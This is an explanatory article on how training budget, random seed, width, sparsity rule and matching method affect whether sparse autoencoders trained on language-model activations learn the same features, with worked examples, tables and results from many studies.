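# How Training Budget and Random Seed Change the Features That Sparse Autoencoders Find

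## What is a feature dictionary, and what does it mean for its training to converge?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each snapshot of that activity by combining a few of them. Researchers call these directions features, name them, and use them to reason about the language model.

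The dictionary depends on the model, the text and the seed, the number that fixes an SAE's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using the same 8 billion tokens (words or word fragments) in the same order. Only the seed differed. One SAE learned a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model that saw only this description could pick out the passages that activate the feature with about 87% accuracy. A one-to-one matching between the dictionaries paired this feature with one for single characters inside longer, often non-English words. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.10, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for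 its contrast, and other features were almost identical in the two SAEs. For example, both have a feature for adverbs of frequency such as "often", with a similarity of 0.97.

### From neurons to a dictionary

For each token, a language model passes a vector of numbers, the activation, from layer to layer. Many individual neurons respond to several unrelated topics, which researchers call polysemanticity. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, bases its approach on two hypotheses that would explain this. The linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. The superposition hypothesis is that a model can store more concepts than it has neurons, because a space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.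 If both hold, a single neuron is a poor unit of analysis, and it makes more sense to look for a large set of directions, only a few of which are in use at any moment.

An SAE looks for them with two layers. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used at OpenAI, an activation $x$ goes through an encoder and then a decoder:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

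The units in the middle are the latents. Each latent has an encoder vector, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, whose product with the activation is the latent's score. The rule $\sigma$ sets most scores to zero, and a latent fires if its value is still nonzero. Each latent also has a decoder vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the firing latents' decoder vectors, weighted by their values in $z$, plus a learned offset. The decoder vectors make up the dictionary, and their number is its width. The width is usually many times the length of the activation. For example, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) used 8,192 latents for activations of 512 numbers.

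The original training loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' values, so training favours solutions in which few latents fire. $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction accuracy to give up for this sparsity. Training usually holds the decoder vectors at length one, because otherwise it could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the values and lengthening the vectors.

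This loss doesn't measure whether features are readable or whether another run would find the same ones. Researchers hope that readable features will emerge as a by-product of reconstructing activations sparsely. The loss also doesn't depend on the order of the latents, so latent 500 in one SAE has no special relation to latent 500 in another, and comparing two dictionaries requires matching their latents first.

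Four choices of $\sigma$ are common in the literature. ReLU keeps every positive score and relies on the penalty for sparsity, but the penalty also shrinks the scores that remain. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest scores on each token, so it needs no penalty and its main loss is just the reconstruction error. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the $Bk$ largest scores across a batch of $B$ tokens, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU keeps each score that exceeds a positive threshold. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a BatchTopK SAE also switches to this kind of threshold at inference, so that the latents that fire on one input don't depend on the rest of the batch.

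### What a run fixes and what it leaves to chance

Before a run, the researcher chooses the layer, the width, the sparsity rule and its $k$ or $\lambda$, the text, and the training budget, which is the number of token activations the SAE trains on. The starting weights and the order of the data are random.

Studies that compare "different seeds" do not all vary the same things. Lim and colleagues varied only the starting weights, keeping the data, their order and all settings constant, and they note that a shared order probably makes the dictionaries easier to match. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, gave each of six runs its own starting weights and data order, then trained two more runs that differed only in data order. Only 30% of the latents in those two runs closely matched. Data order is clearly a source of variation, so a study that varies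 both order and starting weights measures their combined effect.

At a fixed budget, the choice of data also matters. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared random sampling with a method that repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those it already has. With 5 million tokens from the model Gemma-2-2B, the second method selected activation vectors that were on average 29% longer than those in the stream they came from. SAEs trained on such selections reconstructed activations less well than those trained on random samples, but automatic descriptions of their features scored better in 79% of matched comparisons.

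A training budget can include many repeats of the same activation. Li trained some SAEs on 12,288 distinct activations, repeated until the total reached about 33 million, and under 0.4% of latents matched across seeds. A budget figure therefore means little without the number of distinct activations.

### Five things that can settle at different times

In machine learning, "converged" normally means that the loss curve has gone flat. For an SAE, a flat loss curve means that reconstruction has stopped improving, but people who use SAEs mostly care about the features they learn.

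Reconstruction quality tends to level off early in training. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes ReLU SAEs trained on artificial data with 256 known features. Their reconstruction error dropped sharply within a few thousand updates, after which the penalty term fell slowly while the directions kept rotating. On real language models, Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens generally preserved the model's next-word predictions almost as well as a 500-million-token reference. Reconstruction quality also barely depends on the seed. Li's eight runs all captured about 89% of the variance in the activations at one layer, differing by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while most of their latents had no close match in another run.

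Many different dictionaries can have low reconstruction error, and some of them are useless. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary that lets only one latent fire at a time. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each one, but it would have no interesting structure.

Benchmark scores change less consistently with training budget. SAEBench, the standard collection of tests, includes checks of whether a single latent can detect a given concept, and whether suppressing a few latents removes knowledge of one subject while leaving the rest intact. Ghosh and colleagues found that concept detection was broadly unchanged between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Knowledge-removal scores varied widely with architecture and sparsity, and smaller budgets sometimes did better on several tests. It is hard to say what convergence would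 mean for a score that does not rise or fall steadily.

Feature directions take much longer to converge than reconstruction does. Ghosh and colleagues counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same latent in the reference dictionary, with cosine similarities above 0.7. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents were shared at 5 million training tokens and 29% at 50 million. So when reconstruction could improve little further, most latents still had no strong match in the reference dictionary, which was trained for longer.

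A label is a short description of a feature that a person or a language model writes after looking at text that activates it. Two latents can be each other's best match and still get labels with nothing in common. Ghosh and colleagues report one moderately similar pair in which the latent from the SAE trained on 5 million tokens has a label about medical topics, particularly cancer, while its match in the reference SAE has a label about mathematical expressions and code. A label's score measures how well the description predicts when the latent fires. As the Supreme Court example shows, the score can be high even for a feature that another run would never find. Heap et al. (2026) warn in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that high average scores do not guarantee that an SAE has recovered features the model learned and uses in its computation.

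Finally, stopping training too early can lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) documents such a mistake, caught before it did any harm, in a toy network (not an SAE) with 20 features and 20 dimensions. Every feature could have its own dimension, so none should have overlapped. After 1,500 training steps on the sparsest data, 82% of the features seemed to overlap, which looked exactly like superposition, but after 8,000 steps none did. At that sparsity, each feature had appeared in too few batches for the network to learn it in the shorter run.

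Conclusions drawn from a dictionary can also stabilize before its feature directions do. Li compared two methods of predicting how an intervention on one latent changes the latents at the next layer, and the same method predicted better in all eight runs, even though the runs had learned largely different dictionaries. Whether a dictionary has trained long enough depends on how it will be used.

### How long researchers train

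A budget of 500 million tokens is common in benchmark work. Ghosh and colleagues, following SAEBench, used it as their full-data reference, and *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) calls the same figure the "community recipe" for the larger model Qwen3-8B. Publicly released SAEs are often trained on more tokens. Those that Li examined had stated budgets between 2 billion and 8.2 billion tokens. The largest budget here is the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used to train a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4.

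These totals look different after dividing by the width, as the last column of the table does.

| Study | Language model | Width | Largest budget (tokens) | Tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, own runs | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | 200 million | about 12,000 |
| Ghosh and colleagues, narrower SAEs | Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 500 million | about 31,000 |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 1 billion | about 122,000 |
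| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 8 billion | about 244,000 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | 40 billion | about 2,500 |

The GPT-4 dictionary has by far the largest training budget but by far the smallest budget per latent. Budget per latent is a crude measure, because several latents fire on each token and some fire much more often than others. But a latent learns mainly from the tokens on which it fires, so a wide dictionary can have a very large budget and still leave its rarer latents with little to learn from.

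Gao and colleagues studied how the training budget should grow with width under two stopping rules. The first is to get the lowest reconstruction error for a given amount of compute, even if the error is still falling. They thought this was hard to justify for SAEs, which people train for the latents rather than the reconstructions. The second is to train until the error stops improving to within a small tolerance. Under that rule, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, where $n$ is the width, though the individual fits were noisy, especially for GPT-4. A dictionary ten times as wide then needs about four times as many tokens for GPT-2 small and four and a half times as many for GPT-4, so the number of tokens per latent falls by more than half. Gao and colleagues noted that this trend cannot continue forever, because the number of tokens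 per latent would approach zero.

In these experiments, the reconstruction error converged. The exponents don't measure how many tokens it takes for the directions to stop moving or for two seeds to agree. Because reconstruction settles early elsewhere, they are probably best read as a lower bound. The 16-million-latent dictionary did not reach even this standard, because Gao and colleagues ran out of computing power. Templeton and colleagues likewise chose the length of their largest run, with 34 million latents, to get the best result from a fixed computing budget.

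### The hope of a complete list

Much of the early interest in SAEs came from the ambition to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", which Paulo and Belrose trace to a 2022 paper on superposition by Elhage and colleagues. They also trace it to a 2023 essay by Chris Olah, who suggested that this might make it possible to verify, for instance, that "a model will never lie". Such a check depends heavily on the dictionary being complete. If the dictionary contains everything the model represents, then finding no feature for deception is evidence about the model. Otherwise, the training run may have missed the feature.

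By 2024, the researchers building the largest dictionaries knew that their dictionaries were missing features. Gao and colleagues argued that SAEs would have to be very large to recover all the relevant features, and Templeton and colleagues called their own set of features incomplete. If every dictionary is a partial copy of the same underlying list, this is a fairly mild problem, because more width and more training should fill the gaps.

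Treating an SAE's dictionary as the model's true set of features assumes that there is one correct dictionary and that training leads to it. Part of this assumption is called identifiability, which holds when the data and the training objective admit only one dictionary, up to reordering and rescaling. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues see the differences between runs as a challenge to the search for such a canonical set, and want researchers to report consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Paulo and Belrose varied the seed to test the assumption directly. If a model has a single true decomposition and SAEs find it, new starting weights should change only the order of the entries.

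## How do researchers decide that two dictionaries contain the same feature?

Comparing two SAEs requires a definition of "the same feature". Researchers use several definitions, which can give very different results. In the small example below, the overlap between two dictionaries is 75% under one definition and 25% under another.

### Pairing latents by direction

Most studies compare decoder vectors, because a latent's decoder vector is what the latent adds to the reconstruction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, $\cos(a,b) = \langle a,b\rangle / (\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert)$. Calculating it uses the weights of the two SAEs but no text, so it takes little compute and gives the same result every time.

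The simplest way to pair latents is nearest-neighbour matching, which pairs each latent in dictionary A with the latent in dictionary B that has the highest cosine similarity to it. The average of these similarities is the mean maximum cosine similarity, or MMCS. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a way to make SAEs more stable, uses this average as its stability score. However, this method can match several latents in A to the same latent in B and leave other latents in B without a partner.

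One-to-one matching prevents two latents in one dictionary from being matched to the same latent in the other. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the pairing that uses every latent exactly once and has the highest total cosine similarity.

The table below gives invented cosine similarities between the latents of two dictionaries, each with four latents. The first number in each cell is for the decoder vectors, and the second is for the encoder vectors.

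| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.00 |
| A2 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.85 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.40 | 0.10 / 0.05 |
| A3 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.45 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| A4 | 0.05 / 0.00 | 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.20 / 0.15 |

B2 is the nearest neighbour of both A2 and A3 by decoder cosine, but one-to-one matching can use it only once. Pairing B2 with A2 leaves A3 with B3, for a combined cosine of 0.85 + 0.30 = 1.15. Pairing B2 with A3 leaves A2 with B3, for a combined cosine of 0.80 + 0.75 = 1.55. The Hungarian algorithm maximises this sum, so it matches A2 with B3, its second-nearest neighbour.

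### Turning pairs into a score

Song and colleagues average the cosines of the matched pairs and call the result the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of width $n$,

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|\langle a_i,b_j\rangle|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert},$$

where $M$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. Despite the name, the formula involves no correlation between activations, only decoder directions. The absolute value makes a vector and its exact opposite count as a perfect match. This is rather generous for SAEs, because latents normally take only positive values, so two opposite decoder vectors push the reconstruction in opposite directions.

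Paulo and Belrose count shared latents instead of averaging similarity scores. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder cosines and once on the encoder cosines. They call a latent shared if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

A third approach asks how often a feature comes back over many runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, train one anchor SAE and $N$ others that differ only in seed. For each latent $i$ of the anchor, with decoder vector $e_i^{(0)}$, they estimate the reappearance probability as

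$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i^{(0)},e_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\},$$

which is the share of the other SAEs that contain a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In their main setup $N$ is 95, so a stable latent reappears in at least 91 of the other SAEs and an unstable one in at most 4.

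For the example, the scores are as follows.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean nearest-neighbour cosine, starting from A | (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.80 + 0.20) / 4 | 0.700 |
| Mean nearest-neighbour cosine, starting from B | (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.75 + 0.20) / 4 | 0.688 |
| PW-MCC | (0.95 + 0.75 + 0.80 + 0.20) / 4 | 0.675 |
| Latents of A that reappear in B | A1, A2 and A3 | 75% |
| Shared latents | A1 | 25% |

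The nearest-neighbour score depends on which dictionary comes first, so some studies average the two directions. The drop from 75% to 25% comes from the encoders. The encoder matching pairs A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, because 0.80 + 0.30 is more than 0.40 + 0.45. The decoder matching pairs A2 with B3 and A3 with B2. Because the two matchings disagree, neither A2 nor A3 counts as shared.

A2 is arguably left out because of the matching method. Its cosines with B2 are 0.85 and 0.80, well above the threshold, but the Hungarian algorithm paired B2 with A3 in the decoder matching because that gave a higher total similarity. If features were matched to their nearest neighbours instead, A2 would count as shared and the shared fraction would double.

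Such conflicts seem to be uncommon in real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that most latents have the same cosine under both methods and that the shared fraction is essentially the same. Where nearest-neighbour matching gives a higher cosine, the neighbour is already matched to another latent. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the sets of matched features from the two methods had an overlap (intersection divided by union) of 0.978. They use nearest neighbours because this takes much less computation and gives a result for each latent separately.

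### Why the average and the count can diverge

The mean cosine across matched pairs can be the same whether all the pairs are rough approximations or some are copies and the rest are unrelated. If every pair has a cosine of 0.65, the mean is 0.65 and no latent is shared. If 60% of the pairs are exact copies and the rest have a cosine of 0.125, the mean is still 0.65, but 60% of latents can be shared.

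Both effects show up in trained SAEs. For the BatchTopK SAE that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 5 million tokens, the mean matched decoder cosine with the reference dictionary was 0.454. The encoder and decoder matchings gave 66.6% of latents the same partner, but only about 2% met the full shared-latent rule. As Ghosh and colleagues point out, agreement only means that the partner is best under both matchings, so it can still be a poor match.

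*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports a similar gap in SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. In one setup, 48% of latents had a decoder vector with a similarity above 0.7 to one in another seed's dictionary, but under 2% counted as shared. The meaning of a claim like "half the features match" therefore depends on which count is used.

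The 0.7 threshold has a loose empirical basis. In Paulo and Belrose's first pair of SAEs, latents whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed had an average similarity of 0.72, against 0.33 for the others. The similarities formed a high and a low cluster, so a cut-off between them is reasonable. But 0.7 is close to the average of the agreeing group, so it excludes some latents that have the same partner in both matchings.

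Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold for several kinds of SAE. Raising it always reduced the number of stable latents, but the ranking of the SAE types stayed the same. Comparing SAE types at the same threshold is therefore more reliable than relying on the percentages themselves.

The number of runs also affects how precisely researchers can estimate a latent's stability. If a latent's true reappearance probability is 0.7, the estimate from 95 comparisons has a standard error of about 0.05. With four comparisons, the standard error is about 0.23, which is too large to separate stable latents from moderately stable ones.

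Dictionaries trained from different seeds can also have nearly the same number of features that meet a criterion, even when the features themselves differ. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) counts features whose direction has a match in every larger dictionary. In two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained from different seeds, such features made up 48.5% and 48.8% of the latents, although only 54.5% of the latents matched one to one between the two SAEs.

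The shared fraction also depends on whether dead latents are counted. A dead latent doesn't learn a direction that another run could reproduce, so including dead latents usually lowers the fraction. Excluding them can be misleading too. Jedryszek and Crook report that a penalty on large weights raised the shared fraction among living latents from under 2% to about 35%, but it also eliminated most of the dictionary. (They count a latent as alive if its own encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine above 0.1, which is not the usual definition.) One penalised SAE had 1,699 living latents out of 16,384, and 35% of those is about 600, or less than 4% of the original width.

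### How similar are two random dictionaries?

Two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. Their cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 for $d = 768$. Nearest-neighbour matching, however, picks the best of thousands of candidates. The largest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution lies roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean, so the best match among $n$ random directions has a cosine near

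$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}}.$$

For $n = 16{,}384$ and $d = 768$, the formula gives about 0.16. This is slightly too high, as it usually is at realistic widths, and the true average is closer to 0.14. Liu derives a more exact version in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* and uses it to study training length. That version comes within 0.03% of measured values for 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

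This chance baseline depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the width. Multiplying the width $n$ by 16 raises the formula's value only from 0.16 to 0.18, but with $d = 128$ and the original width, the formula gives 0.39. A mean similarity of 0.35 would therefore be clear evidence of common structure when the baseline is 0.16, but no evidence when it is 0.39.

A mean similarity needs to be compared with the baseline because chance similarity alone puts random dictionaries above zero. For random dictionaries, the number of cosines above 0.7 is very close to zero. With 768 dimensions, 0.7 is more than 19 standard deviations from the average cosine, so even a search through every pair in two wide random dictionaries would almost never find such a match. One-to-one matching has a slightly lower baseline than nearest-neighbour matching because each latent can be matched only once.

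Simulation is the easiest way to get a baseline for one-to-one matching. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of SAEs on networks that solve physics equations, reports the mean matched cosine next to the same score for two random dictionaries of equal size. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a random baseline for every stability score it uses. It also treats scores from different pairs of seeds as dependent. Five SAEs give ten pairs, but each SAE appears in four of them, so the ten scores contain less information than ten independent measurements.

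Random directions are a fairly weak baseline, though. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and two SAEs could beat the baseline just because both favour the same high-variance directions. Gerasimov and colleagues use a stricter control, training SAEs on a GPT-2 whose own weights are random. The stable fraction falls sharply in these SAEs over a wide range of thresholds, which suggests that the stability of the ordinary SAEs depends on what GPT-2 learned.

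Some similarity scores are far above chance for uninteresting reasons. When Liu tried resampling, which gives dead units new weights during training, the mean nearest-neighbour similarity jumped to 0.888 early on, then fell below that of SAEs trained without resampling. Starting SAEs from the same weights can also raise scores. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect that this helps explain why other researchers could match features so well between neighbouring layers.

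### Do matched latents fire together?

A decoder vector specifies what a latent writes, but not when. To compare the timing, researchers run both SAEs on the same text. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define activation similarity as

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\sum_t h_j(t)\,h_k(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t h_j(t)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t h_k(t)^2}},$$

where $h_j(t)$ is the value of latent $j$ on token $t$ and the sums run over all tokens in the text. The result is 0 if the latents never fire together and 1 if their values are always proportional. An ordinary correlation also subtracts each latent's average value first. This makes little difference for latents that rarely fire, but two dense latents can have a high $\rho$ merely because both are nearly always on.

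Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder and activation similarity don't constrain each other, even if both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. For example, each SAE might use two latents for one direction, one for English text and one for French. The English latent in one SAE and the French latent in the other then have a decoder cosine of 1 but never fire on the same token. If two perpendicular directions always occur together in the data, their latents have an activation similarity of 1 but a decoder cosine of 0.

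Activation similarity depends on the text used to measure it. Suvorikova and colleagues found that the same five small SAEs differed slightly more from each other on stories about family than on stories about animals. Similarity also falls when a latent in one SAE is split into several in another, each covering part of its activity. The latent's similarity to each part is the square root of that part's share of the squared activation, which is 0.71 for an even split in two and 0.58 for an even split in three. A count of matches can therefore miss a feature that the other dictionary fully covers.

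Some researchers compare dictionaries using optimal transport, which treats each latent's share of the total squared activation as a mass and distributes it over latents in the other dictionary so that the total dissimilarity between matched latents is as small as possible. In one example, two latents both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". Almost 99% of the first latent's mass went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's mass. Under this method, two latents match to some degree, and that degree can depend on which dictionary the comparison starts from.

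### Do matched latents do the same thing?

People who edit a model by suppressing a latent need matching latents to have the same effect, which a high cosine similarity does not guarantee. In the toy network of *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, some latents matched a known direction with a cosine of almost exactly 1, yet suppressing them did nothing. In a good SAE, cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.86 with a measure of how specific a latent's effect was, but in a bad SAE the correlation was only 0.47. Each figure rests on only about 20 latents.

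The most direct test so far comes from image models. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature's contribution at one layer, separately removed the contribution of its match from another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. In the setting with the fewest passes, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7. As a check, Li shuffled the encoder vectors within copies of the SAEs and left the decoders unchanged. All 640 pairs then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none passed.

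Li also gives a formula for the error at the edited layer itself, before later layers transform it:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the activation similarity, and $r$ is the overall strength of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. If the strengths are equal, $c\rho$ must be at least 0.875 to keep the error within the limit of 0.25. With both similarities at 0.7, the error is 1.02, which is worse than the error of 1 from removing nothing. A threshold of 0.7 is therefore far too lax for swapping one feature for the other.

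This formula predicted the outcome of the output test better than the encoder and decoder cosines did. Across settings, it made 23 to 34 mistakes per 2,560 pairs, while the cosines made 57 to 86. It also takes much less compute than the full test because it doesn't require running the later layers for every feature. It can still fail, because later layers can amplify a small difference. One pair had an error of 0.178 at the edited layer and 0.451 at the output, measured on images that Li had not used to select the pair.

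## How much do dictionaries differ when only the seed changes?

Published estimates of the percentage of latents shared by two SAEs trained with different seeds range from about 20% to more than 90%. They vary partly because researchers define a match differently and partly because their SAEs differ in width, sparsity rule, layer and language model. The most detailed measurements come from Paulo and Belrose and from Gerasimov and colleagues. Both groups kept the data and its order fixed, so their figures isolate the effect of the starting weights.

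### Nine runs on Pythia-160M

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth feedforward block of Pythia-160M. They counted a latent as shared only if both its encoder and decoder vectors matched, and the first two runs shared 42% of their latents by this rule.

They then trained seven more SAEs with new seeds, matched all 36 pairs, and counted the latents in each SAE that had no counterpart in any other. With nine SAEs, about 35% of latents were still unique to one run. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each new run, only about 1% would remain unmatched after eight comparisons, so mostly the same latents must be failing to match each time. The unmatched share fell slowly as the number of seeds grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it significantly better than one that falls to zero. Nine runs are a small sample to extrapolate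 from, but they give little reason to expect that a few more runs would match the remaining latents.

The 42% figure is less precise than it looks. An earlier blog post from EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, gave 53% for what appears to be the same experiment, with the same rule, layer, width and budget. In that post, adding a third SAE reduced the unmatched share to 35%. Paulo and Belrose don't explain the change in their paper. Because two versions of one experiment differed by 11 percentage points, a gap of that size between different studies is weak evidence of a real difference.

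The lowest overlap they found was in Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model they tested. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on the same feedforward block, shared only 30% of their latents.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, enough to estimate how likely each latent is to have a match in another run. With two runs, one can only tell whether it has one. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and a $k$ of 64, and was trained on 1 billion tokens of activations from the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

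The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75. Around 52% of latents were stable (at least 0.95) and around 10% were unstable (at most 0.05). Gerasimov and colleagues describe a large group near 1, a smaller one near 0 and relatively few latents in between. With cut-offs this strict, though, about 38% of latents fall between the two groups, and they must average about 0.6 to give an overall mean of 0.75. An experiment with two seeds would classify many of these latents as matched or unmatched largely by chance.

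The mean of 0.75 is the average share of latents in one SAE that have a match in another, so it is the figure to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. The main reason for the gap may be that Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder vectors. Their dictionaries are also half as wide, and the model and training text are different. The choice of the residual stream probably doesn't help explain the gap, because Paulo and Belrose found less overlap there than in the feedforward blocks of GPT-2. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

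### Width, k and layer

Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries overlap less. In EleutherAI's post, more than 30% of the latents in SAEs with 131,000 latents on Pythia-160M failed even a much looser test, which required only that the encoder and decoder matchings give the same partner, however dissimilar. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports the same trend, with 91.8% of latents matched across seeds at a width of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. However, the widest SAEs also had a $k$ of 64 instead of 32, so width may not explain all of the last drop.

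Paulo and Belrose concluded from these results that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. Gerasimov and colleagues' sweep over models, layers and widths suggests that this conclusion is too general. The table below shows a selection of their TopK SAEs, with each cell giving the unstable share followed by the stable share.

| Model and layer | Width 16,384 | Width 32,768 | Width 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
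| GPT-2, layer 4 | 22% / 34% | 16% / 36% | 9% / 39% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3% / 48% | 4% / 47% | 4% / 43% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 14% / 42% | 11% / 56% | 5% / 63% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6% / 51% | 10% / 57% | 47% / 32% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 7 | 4% / 65% | 3% / 65% | 2% / 59% |

At layer 4 of both GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, wider dictionaries were more stable. But at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the unstable share rose from 10% to 47% when the width doubled for the second time, which is hard to explain with any simple rule about width. Small differences in the table probably mean little, because for what looks like the same configuration of GPT-2 at layer 7, 45% of latents were stable in the width sweep and 52% in the comparison of SAE types. Both research groups also kept the training budget fixed as the width grew, so wider dictionaries had fewer tokens per latent, and longer training raises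 overlap.

The effect of $k$, the number of latents that can fire on each token, is more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap at higher $k$, and on GPT-2 the stable share fell from 62% at $k = 32$ to 50% at $k = 80$.

Overlap between seeds also depends on layer depth, but the pattern differs between studies. Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant overlap across the middle layers of Pythia-160M and less in the early layers and the last layer. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that instability fell steadily with depth. At the smallest width, 22% of latents were unstable at layer 4, 8% at layer 7, and 3% at layer 10.

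It is unclear whether larger language models produce less reproducible dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose report that smaller models tend to have higher overlap, but they scaled the width with the size of the activations, so their Llama SAE was also by far their widest. In Gerasimov and colleagues' sweep, Gemma-2-2B's dictionaries usually had fewer unstable latents than GPT-2's at the same width, even though Gemma-2-2B is a much larger model. At layer 7 and the smallest width, for example, 4% of latents were unstable for Gemma-2-2B and 8% for GPT-2. This suggests that Llama's low overlap has more to do with dictionary width than with model size.

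### Are ReLU dictionaries more reproducible than TopK ones?

Findings differ most sharply on how the sparsity rule affects overlap between seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found that ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 learned similar features from different seeds, except when they were trained only to preserve the model's final predictions, in which case the features were quite different. Paulo and Belrose cite this paper and one other earlier study as finding that seeds shared more than 90% of latents. They suggest that the overlap was so high partly because those SAEs had fewer latents, but Braun and colleagues used 46,080, so width is a weak explanation in that case. In their own comparison on GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with ReLU than with TopK, even at similar sparsity.

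Gerasimov and colleagues got the same result with many more runs. They compared five types of SAE at layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$ at once.

| SAE type | Latents firing per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
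| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
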